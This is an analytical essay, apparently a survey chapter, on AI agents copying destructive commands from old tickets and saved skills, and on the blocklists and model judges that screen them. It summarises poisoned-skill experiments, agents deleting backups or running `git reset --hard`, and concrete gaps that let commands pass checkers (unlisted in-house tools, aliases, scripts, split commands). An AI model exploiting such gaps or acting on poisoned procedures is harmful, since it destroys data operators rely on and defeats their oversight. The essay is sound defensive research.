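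The assistant's instructions also affect how readily it accepts a document. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tested fifteen systems on questions they had answered correctly without documents, this time adding text that supported a false answer. The systems adopted the false answer more often under a strict instruction to follow the text than under a softer one, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. They adopted it most often when the false evidence came at the end of the text and least often when it came in the middle. A strict instruction makes sense for an assistant that otherwise invents commands, but it could also make the assistant more likely to accept a bad fix.

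### Procedures that agents save and reuse

Some agents save what worked in one task as a written procedure, called a skill, and retrieve it for later tasks. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dangerous procedure is saved and reused like this. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent installs the harmful script again.

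The experiment had 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. Each episode alternated blocks of malicious and related harmless tasks, nine of each kind in total, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erased everything between tasks except the saved skills. They tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, all using the same language model. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

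In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, the first three malicious tasks more than doubled average harm, from 16.0% to 35.3%. After all nine, it was 41.3%. Adding harmless tasks to the same update did not remove the unsafe step.

In this design, as in the shop, the final request is harmless and the danger comes from the retrieved procedure. The design also separates retrieval from use, which allows a rough estimate of something like a copy rate. On the agent OpenClaw, averaged over two skill-writing methods, 35.3% of new-session tasks retrieved an unsafe skill and 21.3% ended in harm. If all the harm followed such a retrieval, agents acted on an unsafe skill about 60% of the time. This figure does not predict the rate for old tickets, because attackers set the malicious tasks, the harm included sending data to outsiders as well as other unsafe actions, and an agent loads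 a skill as a procedure to follow, whereas a ticket only reports what someone did.

Mao and colleagues also tried removing the danger from skills while keeping the useful steps. In their system, SafeEvolve, one model marks the unsafe passages in a new skill and another deletes or narrows them, without adding any text. SafeEvolve also tracks which skills lead to harm, ranks risky ones lower and eventually retires them. On OpenClaw, the whole system cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut completion of harmless tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that tests each edited skill on harmless tasks before accepting it kept completion at 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

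The evidence that deletion itself reduces harm is weak. The full SafeEvolve system had harmful outcomes in 6 of 150 tasks (4.0%), compared with 11 of 150 (7.3%) without the deletion step, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of saved skills that were unsafe was also similar, at 18.8% with deletion and 18.1% without. The main experiments did not test deletion alone. SecureClaw, an existing tool that relies on fixed rules, did almost as well as the full SafeEvolve system, with harm at 4.7% and completion at 60.0%.

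Deleting a passage can also make a record misleading. If an editor removed the purge from the shop's old ticket, the entry would say that the engineer deleted a directory and the service came back. A reader would conclude that `rm -rf` had fixed the fault, when the real cause was log rotation.

A record's wording may matter as much as its content. *Poison Valleys* (2026) gave models that were repairing faulty code either a misleading explanation of the fault or a misleading repair plan. The plans did more damage than the explanations. A model can reject a wrong explanation and still choose a safe repair, but a plan specifies operations that the model can copy directly into the code. If the same holds for operational records, a postmortem that wrongly blames the database is less dangerous than a runbook with the step "run the purge". That would also be a reason against rewriting tickets as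 direct instructions, which the Purdue assistant's developers did.

### Why models copy from the prompt

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the answer so far. Text in the prompt can therefore strongly influence what follows. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described components that carry out part of this process, which they named induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. Once an assistant has written `shopctl`, an induction head would raise the probability of `purge`, because `purge` follows `shopctl` in the ticket.

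That work is now several years old, and its strongest evidence came from very small models. It explains how a model can repeat a sequence, but not why it would recommend one command over another. Experiments on retrieval mostly measure the model's answers, not the internal process that produces them. *RAG-Stress* states that its results do not identify an attention mechanism.

If copying does work roughly like this, unfamiliar commands may be especially easy to copy. `rm -rf` appears many times in training data, often with warnings and safer alternatives, while the model's only information about `shopctl` comes from the ticket. The commands a model copies most faithfully might therefore be the in-house ones that a blocklist is least likely to contain. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compares familiar commands with unfamiliar ones.

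Retrieved text can also affect a checker that is a language model and reads the passages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that safety models sometimes reversed their verdicts when retrieved documents were added to their input. Changing the search method made reversals less frequent for four of the five models tested but did not eliminate them. A pass-through rate measured on commands alone might therefore not hold for a checker that also reads the shop's ticket, which includes a reassuring note that the service came back. The ticket can't change the verdict of a pattern checker that reads only the command.

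## How a pattern checker works and what it must miss

A typical blocklist stops a copied `rm -rf` but allows an unlisted command such as the shop's `shopctl purge --all`. Adding patterns can catch some of these commands, but no pattern works for commands that are harmless on one machine and destructive on another.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose the shop's assistant gives the engineer the old fix as a single line, `rm -rf /data/exports && shopctl purge --all`. The `&&` makes the shell run the second command if the first succeeds. A checker between the assistant and the engineer could work as follows:

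1. Extract the commands from the answer, for example by taking everything in code formatting.
2. Normalise each command by collapsing repeated spaces and removing quotation marks that don't change its meaning.
3. Split compound commands, so that the line above becomes a deletion and a purge.
4. Compare each command with every pattern on the list.
5. Take the most severe verdict that any matching pattern gives.
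6. Block the answer, show it with a warning, or suggest a safer command.

The patterns are usually regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of strings. For example, `rm +-rf` describes "rm", one or more spaces, and then "-rf", so it matches the shop's deletion whatever directory follows. It also matches the command in an answer that says "never use `rm -rf` on this host", because the match doesn't depend on the surrounding sentence.

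The checker applies the most severe verdict to the whole answer. In the shop's line, only the deletion matches a pattern, so the checker blocks the purge only because it is in the same answer. If the engineer then asks for the second step on its own, or an agent sends its commands one at a time, the checker receives the purge alone and allows it.

### AgentTrust's patterns and rules

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source checker that examines an agent's actions before they run. The agent's software supplies each action as a record with the command in its own field, so the checker doesn't have to find commands in prose. Yang doesn't describe a step that splits the command text, and the checker applies its patterns to the whole text.

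A normaliser first rewrites the text in up to nine ways, for example by replacing a variable with its value when the same text sets that value. It never runs any part of the command, because doing so could cause the damage the checker is meant to prevent. AgentTrust then checks the original and every rewritten version and keeps the most severe result, so an extra version can add an alarm but can't remove one.

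Next, the checker uses 42 patterns to search for signs of risk in files, shell commands, network traffic and credentials. The verdict comes from 170 policy rules, which cover familiar dangers such as recursive deletion as well as cloud permissions, containers and database privileges. Each rule specifies a regular expression, the types of action it applies to, a risk level and a verdict. "Allow" and "warn" both let the command run, while "block" stops it and "review" sends it to a person or a second policy.

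AgentTrust also searches 37 fix rules for a safer command unless the verdict is "allow". For `chmod 777`, which lets every user on a machine change a file, it suggests `chmod 755`, which lets only the owner change it. The suggestion doesn't change the verdict, so the original command stays blocked.

The shop's `rm -rf /data/exports` appears to fall under rule SH-001, "Block recursive force delete", which has the highest risk level. The rule must also depend on the path, because Yang expects the checker to allow `rm -rf ./node_modules`, which deletes code libraries that a developer can download again, and to block `rm -rf /`, which targets the whole file system. The shop's directory lies outside any project folder, so the checker would probably block the command. None of the six fixes that Yang prints is for recursive deletion, but a sensible one would list the files first.

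### The purge in the same checker

The table compares the likely results of sending the shop's two commands separately, if no broad pattern matches the word "purge".

| Stage | `rm -rf /data/exports` | `shopctl purge --all` |
|---|---|---|
| Normaliser | Nothing to rewrite | Nothing to rewrite |
| 42 risk patterns | Probably a match | No match |
| 170 policy rules | SH-001 matches | No match |
| Verdict | Block | Allow |
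| Stated confidence | At least 0.80 | 0.60 |

AgentTrust is designed to return "allow", with a confidence of 0.6, when a command matches no rule, so it allows the purge. Yang confirms this default with tests on five harmless commands, such as `git status`. If an error occurs inside the checker, the verdict is instead "review", with a confidence of 0.3, so a broken rule could stop the purge.

AgentTrust has an optional language-model judge, and Yang notes that operations on niche tools go uncovered until someone adds a rule or the judge examines them. In the main algorithm, however, the judge examines only actions with a "warn" or "review" verdict. The purge gets "allow", so it would never reach the judge. In another configuration that Yang tested, the judge examines everything the rules don't block. The judge might then suspect `purge --all` from the wording, but it would still have no description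 of what the command does.

AgentTrust also looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions, such as listing data, disabling a safety feature and then deleting in bulk. It recognises each step by a regular expression, so it would miss this sequence if the bulk deletion were written in a form that the expressions don't cover.

The instructions for labelling Yang's test cases lead to a different verdict on the purge, because labellers consider what a command does, while the rules match only its text. Labellers first ask whether anyone could undo the action without outside help, such as a backup. If not, the risk is at least "high" and the correct verdict is normally "block", so the purge should be blocked on the live machine.

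### Text and effect

*One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) defines a deny-rule as a predicate over a command and its arguments, meaning a test that gives true or false for each command text. A blocklist blocks a command if at least one of its rules gives true. In symbols, let *r*(*s*) be 1 if rule *r* matches the text *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. The verdict of a list *L* is then

$$B_L(s)=\max_{r\in L} r(s)$$

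where 1 means "block" and 0 means "pass".

Damage is a change in the state of a system, such as an order table losing all its rows. Whether a command causes damage depends on its text *s* and on the state *x* of the machine when it runs, including which programs the machine has, what its directories contain and whether a backup exists. Let *D*(*s*, *x*) be 1 if running *s* in state *x* destroys something that somebody needs, and 0 otherwise. The blocklist's result does not depend on *x*. *One Goal, Many Commands* points out that the operations a command performs are determined only when it runs.

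The shop can add a rule for any destructive command that somebody anticipates, but a longer list doesn't help when the same command is harmless in one state and damaging in another. The shop's `rm -rf /data/exports` is such a command if the directory once held expendable copies and now holds the only tax records. Suppose that *D*(*s*, *x*₁) = 0 and *D*(*s*, *x*₂) = 1. Any rule that uses only *s* gives the same result in both states, so it either blocks the command and raises a false alarm in *x*₁, or allows it and misses the damage in *x*₂.

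The effect of an in-house command can also change. If `shopctl purge --all` empties only a cache, an engineer might reasonably leave it off the blocklist. A later release of `shopctl` could make the same command empty every table, and a pattern checker couldn't detect the change because the command text would be identical.

Yang acknowledges that AgentTrust's rules cannot "even in principle" follow the data that a running command handles. Yang's example is an upload command that may be harmless or catastrophic, depending on the file it sends.

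A checker can narrow this gap if it has information about the machine. For example, a rule that checks the host name could allow the purge on test hosts and block it on live ones. AgentTrust's action record has fields for the tool, the command, its parameters, the session and the time, but none specifically for the host or its environment. Even with such a field, someone has to decide in advance which facts matter. A rule about live hosts would not protect a test machine that holds the only copy of the tax records.

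### Where unlisted commands come from

Companies write their own tools, which the maintainers of a public rule set have no reason to know about. The word "purge" at least suggests danger, but if the shop's engineers put the same steps into a script called `fix-disk`, the name suggests a repair, and the deletion appears only inside the script file. Engineers also define short names, called aliases, for long commands. AgentTrust can replace an alias with the full command if the same text contains the definition, but engineers often keep the definitions in a settings file on their own machines.

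Broader patterns catch some of these commands but also cause more false alarms. A pattern for the word "purge" would block the shop's command but miss `fix-disk`. It would also block `pip cache purge`, which only clears stored copies of packages that a developer can download again.

Software vendors and cloud providers add to the problem because each has its own commands and regularly releases new ones. Sometimes a command is destructive only because of a file it reads. Terraform, for example, is a tool that changes cloud infrastructure to match a configuration file. If a colleague has deleted a database's entry from the file, `terraform apply` can delete the database itself. Engineers use the same command for harmless changes, so blocking it would stop much of their routine work.

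A database query can be dangerous because of its condition. Suppose an engineer at the shop found some faulty orders on 3 October 2024 and deleted every order created since 1 October, which removed two days of orders. Run two years later, the same statement would delete two years of orders. A rule against deletions without a condition would not block it, because it has one. A rule against all deletions would, but it would also block every routine clean-up.

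Programs can also delete data through an API, an interface that accepts requests from other software. A request to an in-house service might contain only an address and the word "reset". A rule for shell commands may not cover that request, even if it has the same effect, because each AgentTrust rule applies only to certain types of action.

Some answers describe a destructive action without giving a command. The shop's assistant might say that the earlier fix involved "removing /data/exports". A checker that extracts text in code formatting would find no deletion command, and the engineer would then type one himself. This is mainly a risk with assistants that give advice, because an agent has to turn the description into an action, which a checker can examine.

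Finally, an ordinary command can be destructive solely because of its target. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent has to keep a database's disk use below 80%. The agent finds a backup volume that is 95% full, with a directory called `/backups/active/`. It takes "active" to mean backups still being made and deletes the directory's contents with `rm -rf`. The directory held the database's only active restore points, the copies engineers could use to recover it after a disk failure.

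In the scenario, the command has valid syntax, the agent has permission to run it, and it matches the site's patterns for authorised commands. The scenario is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. The command also differs from the shop's purge because it is a recursive deletion, which many blocklists would stop whatever the target. The example applies to companies that permit deletions in their backup directories, as they may need to if an agent clears out old backups. There, the command for deleting an expired backup may differ from the command for deleting the last good one only in the directory name.

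### Misses and false alarms in 10,000 answers

These invented numbers show how much a few unlisted commands can matter. Suppose the shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers. For 400 of them, the search returns a ticket with a destructive command, and the assistant copies the command into 200 of those answers. In 180 of the 200, the command is in a form on the blocklist, and in the other 20 it is not. The checker catches 99% of those 180. It also blocks 1% of the remaining 9,800 answers, which we assume contain no destructive commands.

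| Answers | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied command, listed form | 178 | 2 | 180 |
| Copied command, unlisted form | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| No destructive command | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 276 | 9,724 | 10,000 |

About 22 destructive commands pass, and 20 of them are in unlisted forms. The checker catches 89% of all the copied commands, well below the 99% that a test on listed forms alone would report. If *u* is the unlisted share of copied commands and *k* is the share of listed forms that the checker catches, the pass-through rate is

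$$t=u+(1-u)(1-k)$$

With *u* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.99, the share that passes is 0.109, or about 22 of the 200 commands. Perfect detection of the listed forms would block only two of those 22, while adding patterns for half of the unlisted commands would block about ten. If half of the copied commands were unlisted, about 101 of the 200 would pass, even though the checker would score 99% on a test of listed forms.

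The 99% is generous, because AgentTrust let through 5.4% of the actions it should have blocked in Yang's own 300-case test. The 10% unlisted share is a guess, and it would probably be higher at a company with many in-house tools.

Precision is the share of blocked answers that really contain a destructive command:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{178}{178+98}\approx 65\%$$

About one in three blocks is therefore a false alarm. This share depends on how often the assistant copies destructive commands. If a better assistant copied 20 instead of 200, with the same share of unlisted forms and the same error rates, the checker would correctly block about 18 answers and wrongly block about 100. Precision would fall to roughly 15%. Engineers would see fewer dangerous commands, but most alarms would be false, and they might get used to overriding them.

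### Older warnings about incomplete lists

Security specialists described this weakness long before anyone connected a language model to a shell. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of common software flaws. Its 2006 entry *CWE-184* covers protection that relies on an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. *CWE-184* notes that such lists "often only address the most well-known bad inputs". MITRE recommends using them only to detect suspicious activity, alongside other protections that accept only input known to be good.

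MITRE is mainly concerned with attackers, who can write the same input in so many ways that a list is likely to miss some. The shop has no attacker, and its engineer wrote the purge in the normal way. Accidents are easier to handle in that nobody is searching for gaps in the list. But the list can still miss an in-house command, and a company that tests its checker only against known attacks may never notice.

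The manual for sudo, a program that lets Unix users run commands with administrator rights, has a similar warning. An administrator can let a user run all commands except a few marked with an exclamation mark. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, a copy of the 2025 manual, calls this approach "generally not effective" and the restrictions "advisory at best". A user who can run everything else can get the same result in other ways. The manual for a much older version, 1.8.8, on sudo's own website, gives the same warning.

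The manual adds that once sudo has started a program, that program can do anything, including run other programs. The same is true of the shop's `fix-disk` script. A checker that approves the script by name does not examine the commands inside it unless it also checks each one as it runs. Sudo can check commands this way on many systems, though not every program works correctly with this checking turned on.

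Permitted commands can also be hard to describe with text patterns. In another example from Arch Linux, an administrator writes a rule to let an operator read one set of log files. The rule's wildcard matches spaces, so the operator can add a second file to the command and read that too. An allowlist of loose patterns may admit commands that nobody meant to permit. The manual suggests using a stricter regular expression.

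### The case for a blocklist

Blocklists are still useful despite these gaps. In the invented example, the checker reduces the number of destructive commands that reach engineers from 200 to 22. A simple pattern is enough to catch most accidents, such as an agent being about to delete a whole file system with a familiar command.

Pattern checking is also fast. In Yang's tests on a laptop-class processor, AgentTrust took a median of 1.7 milliseconds per action using rules alone, while DeepSeek-V3, a language model used as a judge over the internet, took about 1.3 seconds. A company can therefore check every command with patterns and use slower methods only for the cases that need them.

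A pattern checker with the same rules also gives the same command the same verdict every time, whereas a hosted language model may give a different verdict the next time. AgentTrust's report includes the identifier of each rule that matched. After an incident, an engineer can find out why the checker allowed a command, add a rule and confirm that it works. But the new rule comes too late to save the data already lost. AgentTrust's own list grew from 22 rules in version 0.2 to 170 in version 0.4, and Yang added some of them after test cases exposed gaps.

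These are good reasons to use a blocklist, but not to rely on it alone. Yang makes the same point and recommends isolating agents from the rest of the system, giving them as few permissions as possible, keeping logs and having people review irreversible operations. A company can also change AgentTrust's default verdict to "review", which would hold back the purge but, like an allowlist, would cause more false alarms. He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly, but they give no measurements.

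The blocklist's gaps are easiest to close for in-house commands. The shop's developers knew when they wrote `purge --all` that it empties every table, so they could have supplied a blocklist pattern for it with the first release of `shopctl`. They would need to do the same for every destructive option they add later, and for scripts such as `fix-disk` that call the tool.

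## Controlled tests of command checkers

Researchers test a checker by collecting commands, labelling each one dangerous or safe, and counting how many of each kind the checker blocks. The detection rate is the share of dangerous commands blocked, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe commands blocked.

The most detailed comparison is in *CARE*, which tested twelve set-ups on the same 549 shell commands. The set-ups included a plain list of patterns, several language-model judges and no checker. Of the 220 dangerous commands, 137 came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack simulations, and 71 from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky code. CARE's developers added the other 12, all well-known attacks. Of the 329 safe commands, 299 came from NL2Bash, a public collection of shell commands with English descriptions, and 30 from everyday software development. The developers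 tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands and kept near-copies of those out of the test.

Only 26 of the 220 dangerous commands are classed as destructive. Most of the others expose credentials, loosen permissions, install something permanent or reach outside the folder where the agent should be working.

### CARE's four scores

CARE gives each command four scores between 0 and 1:

- Meaning: the kind of action. Reading a file scores 0, fetching something over a network 0.40, and wiping a disk 1.
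- Path: the files the command touches. Writing to a system folder scores far higher than reading from it.
- Pattern: the strongest match among 139 rules. Each rule has a recorded origin: 92 come from MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, 31 from GTFOBins, a public list of Unix programs that people can misuse, and 16 from the developers.
- Structure: the way the command is put together, such as whether it passes text to another program to execute.

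A weighted sum combines them:

$$\text{score}=0.3\,s_{\text{meaning}}+0.3\,s_{\text{path}}+0.3\,s_{\text{pattern}}+0.1\,s_{\text{structure}}$$

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. If the score falls between these thresholds, CARE blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough and otherwise sends the command to a language model. A version without the model blocks every command in this range.

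In one of the paper's examples, an agent uses the copying program `rsync` to send a finished build to another machine. The command scores 0.40 for meaning, 0.75 for pattern, and 0 for path and structure:

$$0.3\times0.40+0.3\times0+0.3\times0.75+0.1\times0=0.345$$

That is just below the blocking threshold. The language model judged the command safe, and CARE let it run.

The same arithmetic suggests that CARE would allow the online shop's `shopctl purge --all` without calling the model. CARE assigns a meaning score of 0.35 to any program it doesn't know. The purge names no file, matches no obvious rule and has a simple structure, so its total is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. CARE would probably block the shop's `rm -rf /data/exports`. The paper gives another recursive deletion a meaning score of 0.95, which alone adds 0.285 to the total. That falls in the middle band, where CARE blocks a destructive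 command outright if its meaning score is that high. Both verdicts would probably match those of a simple blocklist.

A stricter setting lowers the first threshold to 0.10, just below the purge's score. In the version without the model, this raised detection from 75.9% to 96.8% and false alarms from 1.8% to 23.1%, with CARE blocking 46 more dangerous commands and 70 more safe ones. The paper doesn't list these commands, but an unknown program with no other warning signs scores exactly 0.105, so many of them may be commands with programs CARE didn't recognize. Lowering the threshold below that score has much the same effect as changing a blocklist's default verdict for unlisted commands.

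### Patterns compared with model judges

The plain-pattern baseline is a list of 22 patterns for high-priority dangers. The main model judge is Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model that received each command with a description of seven kinds of harm. CARE uses the same model for its uncertain cases. Granite Guardian is a small IBM model for screening unsafe text. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of commands.

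| Checker | Dangerous blocked (of 220) | Destructive only (of 26) | Safe blocked (of 329) | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 patterns | 38 | 13 | 0 | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, a larger rule-based checker | 126 | 22 | 1 | 0.02 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B as judge | 148 | 22 | 37 | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 181 | 24 | 151 | 17 ms |
| CARE without the model | 167 | 23 | 6 | 0.34 ms |
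| CARE | 167 | 23 | 3 | 2.3 ms |

The short pattern list blocked no safe commands but missed 182 dangerous ones. The model judge caught 148 dangerous commands but blocked one safe command in nine. When given only a general safety instruction instead of the seven harms, the same model caught fewer dangerous commands (139) and blocked more safe ones (56).

CARE has no clear lead on destructive commands alone. It caught 23 of the 26, and the model judge and the larger rule-based checker each caught 22. The 95% confidence interval for CARE's detection rate is wide, from about 71% to 96%, because there were so few commands. The 22-pattern list caught only half, although these should be the easiest commands to list.

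The model made little difference to CARE's results in this test. Of the 117 commands in the middle band, CARE blocked 94 on strong evidence and passed 23 to the model. The model kept 20 of those blocked and released three harmless `rsync` transfers. This reduced false alarms from six to three, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

Yang found a similar ranking in the 300-case test of AgentTrust. A 50-pattern blocklist judged 49.3% of cases correctly, a model judge 82.3%, and AgentTrust's own rules 95.0%. In both comparisons, though, the winning rules came from the people who ran the test. Qwen3-Coder-30B is also far from the strongest model available, so its score doesn't show the best a model judge can do.

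### What each layer of CARE contributes

The developers also ran CARE without the language model and switched off one score at a time.

| Score switched off | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| Meaning | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| Path | 52.7% | 1.5% |
| Pattern | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| Structure | 73.2% | 1.8% |

CARE's most useful layer is the meaning score, which comes from a dictionary of about 250 program names. The dictionary would not include `shopctl`, so this layer has the least information about in-house tools. The shop could add an entry that marks the purge as destructive, and CARE would then block it, but somebody would have to think of adding the entry first, as with a blocklist pattern.

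Without the patterns, CARE caught 33 fewer dangerous commands but raised one false alarm instead of six. These comparisons probably exaggerate the value of each layer. If the thresholds stay the same, switching off a score lowers the total for every command that had points from it, so a command can fall below the threshold for blocking even when the other three scores give enough evidence to block it.

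The rules' contribution to detection varied by source. Removing the 92 rules from MITRE's catalogue eliminated 17 detections, while removing the 16 rules that the developers wrote themselves eliminated 15. The 31 GTFOBins rules accounted for only one. The catalogue rules had an advantage, because Atomic Red Team labels its simulations with techniques from the same catalogue.

### Harmless commands that look dangerous

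CARE's false-alarm rate of 0.9% depends on which safe commands the developers chose. They also built a pool of 547 other safe commands from NL2Bash, 170 of which contain text that often signals danger. One of these finds temporary files in `/tmp` and deletes them with `rm`, a routine clean-up that a checker would block if it reacted to the deletion alone.

The developers drew three samples from this pool to pair with other sets of dangerous commands. CARE's false-alarm rate on these samples was 8.1% to 13.0%, about nine to fourteen times its rate in the main test. The model judge blocked 22% to 25% of the safe commands. The 22-pattern list blocked at most 1.6% because its patterns are narrow.

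The paper doesn't report a separate false-alarm rate for the 170 look-alikes, which make up 31% of the pool. CARE's false-alarm rate on one sample was 11.6%. If that sample had the same mix as the pool and every false alarm was a look-alike, CARE blocked about 37% of the look-alikes in it. The figure is lower if some of the false alarms were ordinary commands.

On 300 everyday tasks from another public collection, CARE blocked one harmless command, the model judge blocked 44, and Granite Guardian blocked 131. When agents had up to five turns per task, they completed 65.3% of the tasks with CARE, the same share as with no checker. They completed 57.7% with the model judge and 49.3% with Granite Guardian.

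*CARE* estimates what its main results would mean if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would catch about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 90 harmless ones. The model judge would catch 67 and block more than 1,100 harmless ones. At the false-alarm rates from the harder samples, CARE would block between 800 and 1,300 harmless commands. Engineers who routinely delete old logs and clear disks probably run more look-alikes than the main test contains.

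### Rewritten commands and commands written by a model

The developers also tested 250 rewritten versions of dangerous commands. The 22-pattern list caught 39.2% of them, CARE 90.8% and the model judge 98.4%. Their false-alarm rates on the matching safe commands were 0.4%, 11.6% and 25.2%, respectively. CARE's detection rate ranged from 84% to 98% across five kinds of rewriting. These results matter more for deliberate attacks than for accidental copying.

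In another experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote 600 commands in response to harmful requests, and the developers ran them in an isolated test environment. With no checker, 449 ran successfully. CARE reduced this to 224 when it relied on its scores alone, but only to 315 when its model also reviewed the commands. The model had released 92 commands that the scores would have blocked, and 91 of those ran. The developers suggest that the model was too lenient because the same model had written the commands. A company that uses one model to both write and review commands could have the same problem.

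A successful run may not cause damage, so the counts are better for comparing checkers than for estimating harm. They also show that a model reviewing uncertain cases can undo correct blocks, though this never happened in the main test.

### Tests of whether a command is valid

A high detection rate can also come from a test of whether commands are valid rather than whether they are dangerous. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) describes a checker that caught 95.8% of invalid commands, which are those the machine can't run as written, with a false-alarm rate of 10.0%. The test contained 9,930 commands for 482 installed programs. One fifth were valid examples from a public collection of command summaries, and Althoubi made the rest by introducing errors.

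The checker uses the shell's own parser to find faulty syntax, searches the machine for the named program, and compares the command's options with those in the program's help text. The syntax and program checks caught every error they were meant to catch, with no false alarms. The options check caught 91.6% of invalid options and caused all 198 false alarms, each time because the checker had failed to find a real option in the help text. When Althoubi made the checker ignore one ambiguous type of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and the checker caught just as many errors.

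The shop's `rm -rf /data/exports` would pass all three checks because it is a valid command. So would `shopctl purge --all`, if the help text mentions `--all`. If it doesn't, the checker might block the command, but not because it is dangerous. Althoubi states that the method cannot catch "a valid command with a harmful effect".

Such a checker could still be useful for old records. If a later version of `shopctl` had dropped an option that appears in a two-year-old ticket, the checker could catch the outdated command before anyone ran it. It is unclear how often this would help. In a small trial, all 42 commands from a Claude model were valid.

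### Clearer rules for model judges

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports a test of how much it helps a model judge to have rules that spell out the line between dangerous and harmless commands. Beno works at Agent Approve, which is building a product around such rules. The main test used decision models, which return a probability for each rule instead of writing an answer. A rule matches if its probability is at least 0.5.

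The full data set has 2,643 synthetic agent actions and labels for 28 rules. Beno kept 1,108 actions for the final test, which used the 23 rules against hazards that a model could judge from the action alone. Each rule had a one-sentence definition and a longer version with examples and counterexamples. For permanent deletion, the examples include removing a folder with `rm -rf`, even if it is marked safe in a comment, and deleting database records with or without a condition. Counterexamples include a dry run, a move to a recoverable trash folder, and a deletion command quoted in a document.

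All 23 models in the comparison detected more hazards with the longer rules than with the short ones, with gains of 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. The false-alarm rate per rule fell for 21 of them. For Jev 1.14, the model Beno chose for the product, the detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the number of harmless actions interrupted fell from 77 to 12 out of 252.

The large number of interruptions comes from checking many rules at once. With the short rules, Jev's false-alarm rate was only 2.49% per rule. If a checker applies *n* rules, each with a false-alarm rate *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless action is

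$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 23 rules each had a 2.49% error rate and their errors were independent, about 44% of actions would trigger at least one error. Jev's actual rate was 30.6%, partly because errors on different rules tend to fall on the same action. A company that adds a rule for every in-house command should measure interruptions per action, as Beno recommends, because low error rates on individual rules can add up to a high total.

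Some of the improvement may reflect closer agreement with the definitions used for labeling. The labels follow the longer rules, so a model lost points if it reasonably read a short definition more narrowly. AI models also wrote the actions and the labels. On 320 actions from new scenarios, Jev's detection rate still rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and it interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions, down from 15.

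Papers also define hazardous commands differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Beno's deletion rule counts `rm -rf node_modules` as a hazard, whereas Yang expects AgentTrust to allow nearly the same command. Blocking such commands would raise a checker's detection rate in Beno's test and its false-alarm rate in Yang's.

Beno also replaced the names of commands and services in the examples with general descriptions. The ten strongest models' detection rates fell by at most half a percentage point, so they could apparently recognize what common commands do without seeing them named in the examples. For `shopctl`, a model would need a description of what the command does, although the word "purge" strongly suggests deletion. The shop could add "`shopctl purge --all` empties every table" to the deletion rule's examples, but Beno didn't test rules for private tools.

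### Replaying a destructive reset

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, returned an agent to a situation where a command had already caused damage, rather than scoring a list of commands. In the original incident, a rebase (an operation that reapplies changes on top of a newer version of a project) stopped, and a coding agent then ran `git reset --hard`, which wiped out uncommitted notes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a guard, a small program that inspects every shell command and blocks destructive ones.

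For the replay, he made two copies of the project as it stood before the fix and added the guard to one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy and never tried the reset. In all six runs, it inspected the uncommitted changes, saved them to a separate file and then repaired the project.

Neither copy failed, but the guard never had to act, so the result is no evidence for or against it. The result isn't strong evidence that the model no longer makes the mistake either, since zero failures in six runs is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% (95% Wilson interval). The model also differed from the ones in the original incidents. The planted-runbook experiment by Patel and colleagues had a similar problem. A more informative replay would include an old note that recommends the reset and count how often the agent follows it.

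In one replay from the same study, the agent did make a mistake without an automatic check, leaving outdated counts in the project's documentation in all three runs. With the check, it corrected the counts in both of the runs it completed. Even this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

### Attack collections and a company's own commands

Nearly all of the dangerous commands in the CARE test come from attack collections. These collections are meant to imitate intruders, so they contain many commands for stealing passwords and few for cleaning up a full disk. The safe commands come mostly from public examples, which use common programs. Althoubi's valid commands are also public examples, and Beno's actions are synthetic because the real ones belong to customers. A company's old tickets may contain far more in-house commands, and none of these tests measures how well a checker would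 handle them.

An older study, *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (Notaro, Haeri and colleagues, 2024), used an operator's own commands, collected from Huawei's internal cloud systems. The researchers kept misspelled commands, unknown commands and calls to script files, because all of these can cause damage. A rule-based system had already classified the commands as safe, risky or never to be run. Experts checked these labels and corrected those that didn't match the real danger.

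Notaro and colleagues first trained a small language model on 71,164 public shell scripts, then on the labelled commands. For the most dangerous class, they report a 22% improvement over earlier methods in F1, a measure that combines detection rate and precision. This suggests that a checker can learn from a company's own history, which public collections can't provide. The labels still depend on what the company's experts know. If the original rules marked an in-house script as safe and the experts overlooked the deletion inside it, the model would learn to treat the script as safe, and the test would count that as correct.

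## Destructive commands and checker errors seen in real use
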